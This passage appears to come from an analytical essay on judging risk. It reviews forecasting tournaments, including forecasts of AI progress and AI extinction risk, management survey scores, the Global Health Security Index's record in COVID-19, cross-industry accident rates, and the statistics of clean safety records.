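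Kahneman and Klein attributed experts' poor long-term political forecasts to the environment rather than to the experts. They argued that the twentieth century would have gone very differently if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each been conceived as a girl, and that nobody could have predicted how. They concluded that forecasting large political events over the long term is impossible.

Later tournaments showed that forecasting over shorter periods is possible and that people can get better at it. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence, paid university teams to forecast events such as elections, treaties and armed clashes. Most of the questions had answers within a year. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different ways of working. This let the project measure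 what each method added:

- Training took less than an hour. It taught people to begin with how often similar events had happened before and to average different estimates. Over four years it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%.
- Forecasters who worked in teams were about 23% more accurate in the first year than those who worked alone.
- The project put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. If they had merely been lucky, most would have fallen back towards the average the next year, but about 70% kept their status.

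These gains are large for such modest measures, but they came from questions with quick, clear answers, where Shanteau would have expected skill to develop.

Combining many people's judgments can produce good calibration, even without selecting anyone. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million contracts on prediction markets. Traders buy and sell these contracts, which pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. On average, across 12 subjects and periods from hours to years, events occurred about as often as the prices implied. But markets set probabilities too high for military conflicts and technology and too low for elections, according to Blizovsky (2026), in *Study from Tel Aviv University*, an article in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan*.

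AI systems have almost caught up with the best human forecasters on this kind of question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Selection also mattered for the AI programs, since a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals.

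### What forecasters expected from AI

The most direct comparison of experts and skilled forecasters on dangerous technology is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped found, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biological threats, made predictions alone and then in groups. They earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

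The specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. Neither group changed the other's mind much in four months of discussion (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

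Nobody can score those estimates yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
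| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress, but the experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. This is weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because faster general progress in AI probably caused all four results.

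The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much machinery would be built to capture carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were again further off. The simplest explanation is that specialists expected more change in their own fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

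Superforecasters had made the same mistake about AI in earlier forecasting contests, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organized between 2021 and 2023. They underestimated progress on benchmarks by the widest margin, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In the second year, machine learning researchers became better calibrated, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. They usually start from how often things have changed in the past, which works well in politics, where most things stay the same for a year, but poorly in a field that is moving unusually fast.

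People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected AI to overtake human workers within 15 years. Their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were too cautious about cybersecurity tasks (a forecast of 62% against an actual 82%) and slightly too optimistic about fixing software bugs (88% against 80.9%). Their forecasts outside the benchmarks were worse. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined revenues of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

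The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give much help to people without specialist training. But the question was about OpenAI's own rating, so they also had to guess how willing the company would be to report bad news about its product.

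Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median member of a panel of AI experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the prize problem about the equations for how fluids flow, according to Todd's (2026) review of the previous 18 months of forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

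Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, with AI experts somewhat closer. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and events they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd's review is informal, and he chose the forecasts himself after having argued for rapid progress. But he also scored his own forecasts and found them too slow. For example, he had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Most forecasters were right that AI would not have had large effects on employment or economic output by now, so their errors were mainly about what AI systems could do and how much customers would pay for them.

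Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. In the oldest known survey of AI scientists, from 1973, the most popular answer about when AGI would arrive was the latest one offered, more than 50 years away, as Muehlhauser noted in his essay for MIRI. That answer was correct. Forecasters in an earlier contest on the website Metaculus also overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, even though they underestimated benchmark scores (*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

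### Whether anyone can judge rare catastrophes

If experts learn from feedback, and rare catastrophes provide almost none, then experts on catastrophe should be badly calibrated. Research on professions provides good evidence that experts learn from feedback. It is less certain that rare catastrophes provide almost none, because people can sometimes learn about an event without experiencing it.

Firefighters are the best counterexample. A commander may see few buildings collapse, but Kahneman and Klein give reasons to trust an experienced commander's sense that one is about to. Commanders have been to many fires and have probably imagined many more over years of thinking and talking about the work. They mentally rehearse a plan to see where it would go wrong. They can imagine a rare event by combining things they have seen often, such as how flames spread and what a weakening floor looks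 like.

Firefighters' skill is less reliable when a fire is unlike those they have learned from. Kahneman and Klein describe a fire in a skyscraper whose steel supports had lost their heat shielding, where nothing in the firefighters' experience had taught them how such a building behaves. The evidence for commanders' skill comes largely from interviews and colleagues' opinions. Nobody has compared their stated probabilities of collapse with a long series of outcomes, so the example shows that people can become good at handling rare events, but not that their probability estimates for those events are well calibrated.

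Insurance analysts, who were on Shanteau's list of good performers, get around the problem differently. A serious fire is rare for any one house, but a company that insures a million houses handles fire claims every week. This approach can't work for a catastrophe that would affect everyone at once.

So an event's rarity matters less than whether its parts are familiar and whether similar cases happen elsewhere. Some of the ways a dangerous technology could fail, such as a stuck valve or a stolen password, are familiar from other industries. But an AI system that is better at planning than its supervisors is much more like the skyscraper. People are also more prone to wishful thinking when they lack feedback, as in the official estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk.

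Scoring also does little to identify forecasters who are dangerously wrong about rare disasters. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. Over a very long run, a forecaster who correctly says 1% every year averages a Brier score of 0.0099, and one who always says 0% averages 0.0100.

The 2022 tournament offers some indirect evidence of poor calibration. One group's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the other's. At least one group is probably far off, because although well-calibrated forecasters can disagree when they know different things, these groups had four months to share what they knew.

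The two groups' records on short-term questions don't show whose estimate of the danger is better. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and how much danger they expected by 2100. The specialists did forecast AI progress better, which is a modest reason to take their estimate more seriously, since a superforecaster who expected AI to remain weak would also have expected it to remain safe. But forecasting how fast a technology will improve is a different task from forecasting whether people will control it, and neither group has a record on the second task.

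## How well organizations are managed and prepared for emergencies

An organization can have sound findings and good forecasts and still fail to act on them. Whether it acts depends largely on how its managers set goals, notice problems and deal with poor work. Researchers used to study this mainly through case studies of admired companies, which is a bad way to learn what works. *The New Empirical Economics of Management* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2014) describes the example of Enron, an energy company that books and case studies praised in the late 1990s for how it hired and promoted talented people. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, business schools moved the case from strategy courses to ethics courses.

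Since the early 2000s, a group of economists has run the World Management Survey to try to score how well organizations are managed without knowing which ones are successful. By 2021 it covered more than 13,000 firms and 4,000 schools and hospitals (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021, *World Management Survey at 18*).

### How the survey scores an organization

For a factory, the survey rates 18 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the overall score is the average. Some practices are about monitoring, such as whether managers track what happens on the factory floor and use the information to improve. Others are about targets, or about how the firm hires, promotes and rewards people and deals with poor performers. The consulting firm McKinsey developed the scoring grid from its own experience, so it began as consultants' opinion about good management, and the economists then had to test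 whether high scores went with good results.

Interviewers ask managers open questions, because a manager who is asked "Do you monitor your production daily?" knows which answer is right. They ask her to describe how she monitors production and what a visitor walking around the factory could tell about each person's performance, and they keep asking for examples until they can choose a score. She knows the interview is about management but not that she is being scored. The interviewers, mostly business students, know only the organization's name, telephone number and industry. The researchers get performance data separately, from sources such as company accounts and hospital league tables. About half the organizations they contact agree to take part, and successful ones are no more likely to agree than failing ones.

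A second person listened to almost three-quarters of the interviews and scored them independently. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89, so people who hear the same interview score it similarly. In a harder test, a different interviewer called a different plant manager at the same firm. Across 222 firms, that correlation was 0.51. Roughly half of the variation in scores is therefore common to the whole firm, and the rest comes from real differences between plants and measurement error. The scores are good enough for comparing large groups, but one organization's score is only a rough guide to how well it is run.

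### Factories, hospitals and schools

*Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2012) reports management scores for factories in 20 countries. American factories had the highest average, 3.35, while Indian factories averaged 2.67. American high schools averaged between 2.7 and 2.8, about the same as Indian factories, although the school and factory surveys have some different questions. On the 16 questions common to every sector, American factories still scored higher than hospitals, and hospitals scored higher than schools.

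American hospitals and shops also ranked first internationally, but American schools ranked in the middle, behind those in Britain and Sweden. A country's general culture or wealth can't easily explain why its hospitals are the best managed while its schools are managed only moderately well. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the British and Swedish schools did well because of recent reforms.

An organization's field is a poor guide to how well it is managed, because scores vary much more within sectors than between them. In manufacturing, a firm's country accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores and its industry for about 12%. The standard deviation among firms was 0.66, slightly more than the gap between the average American factory and the average American school. If schools and factories both varied this much, a randomly chosen school would score higher than a randomly chosen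 factory about a quarter of the time.

The 2012 paper found that government-owned factories, hospitals and schools all scored lower than private ones of similar size in the same country. The average gap was 0.14, mostly because the government-owned organizations promoted people for long service and did little about those who performed badly. According to the 2014 review, the organizations that matched or beat private ones were not-for-profit hospitals and public schools with more autonomy, such as American charter schools. In a summary of the survey, CEPR, a network of economists, described this group too broadly as public hospitals and schools, which seems to contradict its own statement that government-owned organizations score lower in every sector. The results suggest that managers' freedom to act matters more than who owns the organization. Private ownership doesn't guarantee good management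 either, since firms still owned and run by their founders had the lowest average of any ownership type.

### What higher scores predict

Firms with higher management scores tend to perform better, but how much better depends heavily on what is being compared. In the 2012 paper, firms that scored one point higher had about 69% higher sales per employee. Among firms in the same country and industry with similar equipment and similarly educated workers, the difference was about 26%. Within the same firm over time, a one-point improvement went with only about 5% higher sales per employee. This last figure is probably too low, because small changes in the score are mostly noise and firms often reform their management when business is bad.

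An experiment gives better evidence that management causes some of the difference. Researchers gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai and compared them with similar plants that got none. Productivity rose by 18%. Profits rose by about $325,000 per firm in the first year, while the consulting would have cost $200,000 at market rates. Several years later the firms still used about half of the new practices and had spread them to their other plants, but rival firms had not copied them. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen estimate that management accounts for about 30% of differences in productivity, between countries and between firms in the same country.

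Better management also goes with better results outside business. In a study of 100 British hospitals, a management score one standard deviation higher went with a death rate after heart attacks of about 16% instead of 17%, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. In a sample of about 1,000 schools in six countries, pupils at the best-managed fifth of schools scored about a third of a standard deviation above their national average, and those at the worst-managed fifth scored about a third below. These are correlations, and good schools may attract better managers.

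Nigeria's civil service is an exception. Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger studied 4,721 public projects such as dams, roads and boreholes, and found that organizations with higher management scores were less likely to complete them. Organizations that gave officials more autonomy completed more. Rasul and Rogger favor the explanation that close monitoring weakened officials' own motivation to do the job well. If so, practices that help in a textile mill may do harm where work is varied and hard to observe, as it is in research.

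### University departments

For *Herding Cats?* (2014), John McCormack, Carol Propper and Sarah Smith used the method to survey nearly 250 departments at more than 100 British universities. Better-managed departments did better at both research and teaching, even after the researchers allowed for resources and past performance. Many academics would have expected the Nigerian result instead, since universities rely on people who choose their own problems and resent supervision. The link between management and performance held at both teaching-oriented and research-intensive universities, although the older, research-intensive ones had higher management scores on average.

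Performance was most closely related to how departments recruited, kept and promoted staff. This is plausible, because a department that hires and keeps good researchers will produce good research even if nobody tracks their daily work. It also makes the study weaker evidence for targets and monitoring in research. Management practices were not assigned at random, so success may also have made it easier for departments to recruit well.

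The study provides the closest link between management scores and research competence, but it does not measure safe handling. A chemistry department could promote its best researchers and meet its targets, yet still communicate the size limit for explosive batches only by word of mouth, as the professors at Texas Tech did.

### What the survey leaves out

The survey covers how efficiently an organization delivers its existing goods or services. The economists left out strategy, innovation, finance, pricing and leadership because they didn't think anyone could say which practices were better on average. For schools, they also left out safety management. It is unclear whether the practices that earn high scores help innovation. Firms with higher scores spend more on research and hold more patents, and a well-organized laboratory may get more from its budget, but close oversight could discourage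 unusual ideas.

None of the 18 practices for factories is about controlling hazards, though one comes close. Interviewers ask how the plant finds and fixes problems, and have the manager describe a recent case. A plant that does this well would probably also learn from near misses, if its managers count them as problems. The hospital survey covers preventing harm more directly. According to the World Management Survey's *Overview of Management Questions across Sectors*, interviewers ask what tools, such as checklists or bar codes, staff use to make sure they have the right patient.

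Other practices could make safety worse. Economists have long argued that strong rewards for measurable results lead people to neglect what is harder to measure, and the 2014 review uses safety maintenance as an example. A manager who earns a promotion by raising output has a reason to put off an inspection that might prevent an accident. The firm would score well on the survey for rewarding performance, and the missed inspection would not be recorded. Nobody appears to have checked whether this happens often enough to matter. Accident rates would be a more direct test of safety than survey scores.

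### Scoring countries before a pandemic

Hospitals' results with heart attacks show that management scores can predict how well an organization handles emergencies, but hospital staff treat heart attacks routinely. There is some evidence about less familiar emergencies. Andrea Lamorgese and colleagues found that Italian firms with more structured management before COVID-19 lost less of their sales during the pandemic and were more likely to move to remote work. But these firms were doing their ordinary work under difficult conditions, which is a different job from stopping a pandemic.

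The best-known test of preparedness scores involved the Global Health Security Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world. Researchers answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries, using only public information. The questions covered preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, following international rules, and wider risks such as political instability. The average score was 40 out of 100, and the index's developers warned that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

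Both then fared badly in the pandemic. By May 2023, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the global emergency over, each had reported more than 3,000 deaths per million people. South Korea, which the index ranked ninth, and New Zealand, ranked 35th, had each reported less than a quarter of that rate. Vietnam, ranked 50th, reported only 35 deaths in 2020 but more than 30,000 in 2021, so a comparison at the end of the first year would have been misleading.

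Reported deaths are also an unfair measure. Old people are much more likely to die of COVID-19, and rich countries have more old people and better records. Suppose half the population catches the virus in each of two countries, and that it kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. If 20% of people are over 65 in the first country and 4% in the second, the first will have 540 deaths per 100,000 people and the second 148, even though they controlled the virus equally well. If the second country records only a third of its deaths, the first will appear to have done 11 times as badly. Since countries with older populations and better records also tend to score well on the index, raw death counts could make preparation look useless or even harmful.

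Countries greatly undercounted deaths from the pandemic. They reported 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the WHO estimated that about 14.9 million more people died in those years than would have died without the pandemic.

### Trust and the adjusted results

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) tried to correct for these problems by using estimated infections instead of reported cases and adjusting for factors that governments could not quickly change. It covered 177 countries up to September 2021. Age alone explained almost half of the differences between countries in the share of infected people who died. After the adjustments, neither the index nor the WHO's preparedness assessments were meaningfully related to infection rates or deaths per infection.

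Trust predicted infections better. Countries had fewer infections if their people trusted the government, and especially if they trusted one another. Less corrupt countries also had fewer infections. The researchers estimated that if every country had as much trust in government as Denmark, there would have been about 13% fewer infections worldwide, and with Denmark's level of trust between people, about 40% fewer. These estimates assume that trust caused the difference. It may have, since trusting people were more likely to get vaccinated where vaccines were available, but a well-run country also gives people more reason to trust its government. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

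Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about the index in a 2023 paper in *BMJ Global Health*. They compared estimates of each country's excess deaths, including those never reported as COVID-19, with the number expected from its age structure. Countries with higher index scores did better on this measure, even after allowing for income. Some of the researchers had helped create the index, which is a reason for caution. A more serious weakness is that the relationship disappeared when they used excess-death estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, which depend more on reported deaths.

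The early comparisons were biased against rich countries with older populations. With that bias reduced, preparation may have helped on average, but that depends on which estimates of deaths are right. Even if it did help on average, the index could still be far off for individual countries, and it was badly wrong about how its two highest-ranked countries would do compared with others of similar wealth. It is therefore too strong to say either that the index failed completely or that better data have vindicated it.

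One reason is that most of the index measured what a country had, such as laboratories, plans and trained staff, and much less of it measured whether leaders would use them in time. The United States had excellent laboratories, but early in 2020 the government's first test kits were faulty and for several weeks few people could get tested. The index did give the country poor marks for access to health care and public confidence in government, but because it averaged its scores, strengths elsewhere outweighed them. In a real outbreak, a country with excellent laboratories may still fail because sick people can't afford to see a doctor or don't believe official advice.

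Another reason is that the index relied on public information. In October 2016, British officials rehearsed their response to a severe flu pandemic in a drill called Exercise Cygnus. They concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with one. The government did not publish their report until 2020, so it could not affect the index, which ranked Britain second in the world. Ratings of AI companies' safety frameworks have a similar limitation when they rely on what the companies choose to publish.

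The British drill was a better warning than the index, but it simulated flu, and the country's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Britain's plans were mostly about coping with a virus that would spread whatever anyone did, and included little on stopping one through mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine. A drill tests how well people can carry out a plan, so it can't show whether the plan is for the right emergency.

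## How accident rates differ between industries

Accident rates measure actual harm rather than plans or stated priorities. *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, 2005) compares very different activities on one scale to explain why medicine was so much more dangerous than flying. It estimates each activity's rate of catastrophes, usually deaths, per exposure. An exposure is one occasion when something could go wrong, such as a flight or an operation.

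| Catastrophes per exposure | Activities |
|---|---|
| Near 1 in 100 | Repairing complex heart defects in children, climbing several of the highest Himalayan peaks |
| Near 1 in 10,000 | Surgery as a whole, charter airlines, small chemical companies |
| Near 1 in 100,000 | Large chemical companies |
| Near 1 in a million, or better | Scheduled airlines, nuclear power, European railways, anesthesia for healthy patients |

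Some of these figures come from large databases and others from local estimates, so Amalberti and colleagues relied more on the ranking of the activities than on the exact values. This is reasonable when the gaps are tenfold or more.

### The latest figures for planes, trains and roads

Scheduled airlines now do better than the 2005 estimate. ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation, counted four fatal accidents in about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures. IATA counted eight because its scope differs, but that is still only about one per 4.8 million flights.

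With so few accidents, a change from one year to the next is weak evidence that the risk has changed. ICAO counted ten fatal accidents in 2024 and four the next year, and the rate fell by 60%. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a split at least as uneven as ten and four would happen about 18% of the time. Deaths rose over the same period, from 296 to 387, because a single crash killed 260 people. Averages over several years are more informative. IATA reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million for 2012–2016.

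Accident rates also vary widely within the airline industry. Over the last five years, African airlines had 9.37 accidents of all kinds per million flights, while North Asian airlines had 0.18. Many of the African airlines' accidents involved propeller planes, but their rate for jets alone is still nearly 40 times that of North Asian airlines.

Accidents on the European Union's railways killed 750 people in 2024, according to Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025). Only 16 were passengers. Almost two-thirds were people on the tracks without permission, and about a quarter were using level crossings. In 2023, 54 passengers died, 49 of them in one crash at Tempi in Greece. Roads are far more dangerous than trains or planes. About 19,400 people died on EU roads in 2025, according to FERSI's *New Publication from ERSO* (2026).

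### The denominator problem

An accident rate divides the number of accidents or deaths by some measure of activity, and the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. An undated table in Learning from Dogs' *How safe is flying?*, a blog post, shows this clearly:

| | Deaths per billion journeys | Deaths per billion hours | Deaths per billion kilometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 40 | 130 | 3.1 |
| Air | 117 | 30.8 | 0.05 |

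Planes are about 60 times as safe as cars per kilometer, but cars are about three times as safe per journey because flights are much longer. From these figures, the average flight works out to about 2,340 kilometers and the average car journey to about 13. According to the same post, the airline industry usually quotes deaths per kilometer in press releases, while its insurers calculate by the journey.

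Deaths per kilometer can be a misleading way to compare the risks of flying and driving between two cities. Few fatal airline accidents begin while the plane is cruising, so a long flight is hardly more dangerous than a short one. *Measure for measure* (Barnett, 2007) examined 15 fatal accidents on scheduled American domestic jet flights over 20 years and found that 14 of the emergencies arose during takeoff, climb, descent or landing. A journey with two stops is therefore about three times as risky as a nonstop flight between the same cities. In *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks*, published in American Scientist, Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan used this fact to calculate the distance at which flying becomes safer than driving. They divided the risk of one nonstop flight (78.6 deaths per billion) by the risk of driving one kilometer on a rural interstate highway (4.4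 per billion) and got 18 kilometers, which is shorter than any trip for which people would normally consider flying.

Trains and planes in the EU have almost the same death rate per passenger-kilometer, but their rates per trip appear to differ widely. The International Railway Safety Council's *Safety Statistics* gives 2019 rates of 0.09 deaths per billion passenger-kilometers by rail and 0.08 by air. EU passengers made 8.7 billion rail journeys in 2024, according to Travel Extra's *European Union rail journeys reach record level*. With 16 deaths, the rate was about 1.8 per billion journeys. ICAO's figure for airlines worldwide that year was 65 deaths per billion passengers. The per-trip comparison is rough because it compares EU trains with airlines worldwide.

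Accident rates also depend on whose deaths are counted. In 2022, the EU's railways had about one death per 5 million kilometers that trains ran, according to the EU's railway agency (ERA 2024). At that rate, about one in 25,000 train trips of 200 kilometers would involve a death. Most of the people killed would be outside the train, but counting them puts railways much closer to surgery than to airlines on the 2005 scale.

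Nuclear power's accident rate depends heavily on what counts as an exposure. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with major meltdowns at three power stations: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 7,000 reactor-years. The rate falls below one in a million only if the unit is much smaller, such as a day's work by one employee.

Accident rates can also cover different lengths of exposure. Amalberti and colleagues put the risk of death above 1 in 30 for people who climb more than three peaks over 8,000 meters, which takes several expeditions. That is nearly 190,000 times the risk of a fatal accident on a single airline flight, at IATA's five-year average. At that rate, a pilot who makes 15,000 flights in a career has about a 1 in 370 chance of being on a flight with a fatal accident, and the climbers' risk is at least 12 times as high.

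Minor accidents can be a poor guide to the risk of death, although counting them would provide more data. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents on American domestic jets more than doubled, while crashes that killed most of the passengers fell by a factor of eight. Barnett also found that airlines with more nonfatal accidents tended to have lower death rates in the early 1990s. Organizations can still learn from minor accidents and near misses, but their number doesn't reliably show which organization is safer.

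### Five barriers to becoming safer

Amalberti and colleagues compared industries to find out what the safest ones had given up. They describe five barriers an industry has to overcome, roughly in order, to become that safe.

**Limits on maximum performance.** Where people pursue a goal whatever it takes, the risk is close to 1 in 100. Airlines don't let pilots fly in certain weather or with certain equipment missing, even if the pilots are skilled enough to cope, so some flights are delayed or canceled. An equally strict hospital would turn away some patients whose only hope is a dangerous operation. Amalberti and colleagues thought that health care had not yet crossed even this barrier.

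Professionals are safer when they accept less autonomy, just as drivers are safer when they give up some of their own goals for the sake of others on the road. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators accepted common standards and a system for reporting near misses, because a disaster at one plant would have threatened the whole industry. The changes also reduced shutdowns, which saved money. This is harder in hospitals because teamwork has to extend across departments. A surgical team may adapt well when an operation runs late, but the ward waiting for the patient may be unprepared.

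Airline passengers rarely know who is flying the plane and don't mind if the captain changes at the last minute, because they expect any pilot to do the job equally well. Surgical patients feel the same way about their anesthetist, but they often choose their surgeon and remember the name. Anesthetists have standardized their work, while surgeons' results still depend more on the individual. Amalberti and colleagues put the risk of death at close to 1 in a million per anesthetic for healthy patients, and nearer 1 in 10,000 for surgery.

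When an industry becomes very safe, the public tolerates its remaining accidents less, and lawsuits and press attention increase. Professionals and managers then protect themselves with rules that create problems for others, so senior leaders have to arbitrate by weighing the effects on the whole system. In the 1980s, French patients caught HIV from transfusions because blood banks had not tested donations systematically. Later controls made transfusions much safer, but they also made giving blood slower and more demanding, and donors had already lost confidence. Many doctors gave fewer transfusions, and severe anemia, which had almost disappeared, came back.

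Safety rules are hard to simplify because nobody wants to remove one that might matter, so they accumulate. European aviation regulators were producing more than 200 new rules, policies and guidance documents a year, even though airline safety had stopped improving and little was known about which rules helped. New safeguards can also cause accidents. Software that protects aircraft from pilots' mistakes contributed to several accidents and near misses because crews misunderstood what it was doing.

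The last barrier partly reverses the second, because simplifying the rules gives practitioners more freedom. In Amalberti (2016), in *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, the explanation is that safety has two parts:

total safety = imposed safety + managed safety

Imposed safety comes from rules and constraints, while managed safety comes from people's ability to deal with surprises. Amalberti argues that large gains in imposed safety always reduce managed safety, because people who only follow procedures get less practice at adapting. This loss does less harm in an industry with stable, predictable work than in an emergency ward.

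The barriers plausibly describe what safe industries have in common, but they are weak evidence of what made those industries safe. Amalberti and colleagues defined a barrier as something present in every activity below a certain level of safety and absent from every safer one. They looked for barriers in the same industries they were trying to explain, so the method partly accounts for the good fit. Causation could also run the other way. Airlines may have standardized their work because flying was already predictable enough for standard procedures to succeed.

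The comparison between anesthetists and surgeons has a similar weakness. Both work in the same operating rooms, but the anesthesia figure covers only healthy patients, while the surgery figure covers surgical patients generally. Surgeons also have to cut into the body, which is dangerous even when the procedure is standardized. The hundredfold difference therefore can't show how much safer surgery would be if surgeons worked more like anesthetists. A fair test would compare the same operations, on equally ill patients, before and after surgeons standardized their methods.

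### Competent people with poor safety records

Amalberti and colleagues argue that people in some of the most dangerous activities, such as pioneering surgeons and elite climbers, are often highly competent, and that "low safety levels do not arise from incompetence." In their view, accidents are frequent because these experts work at the limit of their abilities, and the more ambitious ones choose riskier methods.

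The death rate among elite Himalayan climbers stayed about the same for more than 50 years, even as equipment and weather forecasts improved. If a lack of skill or knowledge were the main cause of these deaths, the rate should have fallen. Hospitals may show the same pattern. In Amalberti's 2016 account of patient safety, medicine keeps taking on harder cases as it improves, such as surgery on patients over 85. A Dutch study he cites reviewed 11,883 patient records and found that the share of patients harmed by their care rose from 4.1% in 2004 to 6.2% in 2008. Harder cases could explain the increase, but so could better record-keeping.

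Indifference to danger isn't a good explanation either. Amalberti and colleagues presented deep-sea trawler captains with situations in which safety conflicted with the catch. The captains wanted better safety and asked for improved tools to avoid collisions with cargo ships, but they worked in a trade where taking risks is part of earning a living.

Skill can still matter. In 1991, the pilots of a Nigerian jet had to land in a field in the dark, and 44 of the 48 passengers survived. Barnett cites the case to argue that pilots' skill can greatly affect how many people die once an emergency has begun. Lack of experience also causes harm. In discussing the dangers of relying on trainees, Amalberti and colleagues cite a US Department of Veterans Affairs study which found that surgery was riskier in teaching hospitals, even after adjusting for how ill the patients were. But teaching hospitals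 may also attempt harder operations, which the adjustment may not have fully captured. That would support the argument about pioneers instead.

Amalberti and colleagues don't measure the pioneers' competence separately from their reputation, which is the main gap in the argument. To find out how much skill matters, researchers would have to compare more and less able practitioners on equally difficult tasks. The 2005 scale compares different tasks, so it can't separate the effect of skill from that of difficulty. It does support the more limited conclusion that skilled people can still have a poor safety record, so a poor record alone doesn't show incompetence.

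That conclusion matters for research at the edge of a field, where people attempt what nobody has managed before. If Amalberti and colleagues are right, greater skill alone won't make this work much safer, because researchers will use it to attempt something harder. To make it safer, they would also have to accept a limit below the best they could achieve, which requires the self-restraint that Carlsmith distinguishes from technical ability.

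### How many safe trials it takes to show that something is safe

How much a clean record proves depends on the number of trials. Suppose every trial has the same chance p of a catastrophe, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of p that would make such a record only 5% likely:

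(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. The world's airlines make that many flights in four weeks, but the world's 400 or so power reactors would take about 7,000 years to accumulate 3 million reactor-years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which increases the number of trials needed by more than half.

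When a technology has had few trials, a clean record can rule out only very frequent disasters. This is also why fifty years without nuclear war are weak evidence that the risk is low. The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster in 1986. By this calculation, those 24 successes were compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%. Over the whole program, two of 135 flights ended in disaster, a rate of about 1.5%.

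The rule also assumes that the technology stays the same and that each trial is a real test. The next airline flight will be much like the millions before it, but if a developer replaces its product every few months, the old record applies to the new version only to the extent that both versions would fail in the same ways. Tests in which a system had no opportunity to cause serious harm don't count towards n.

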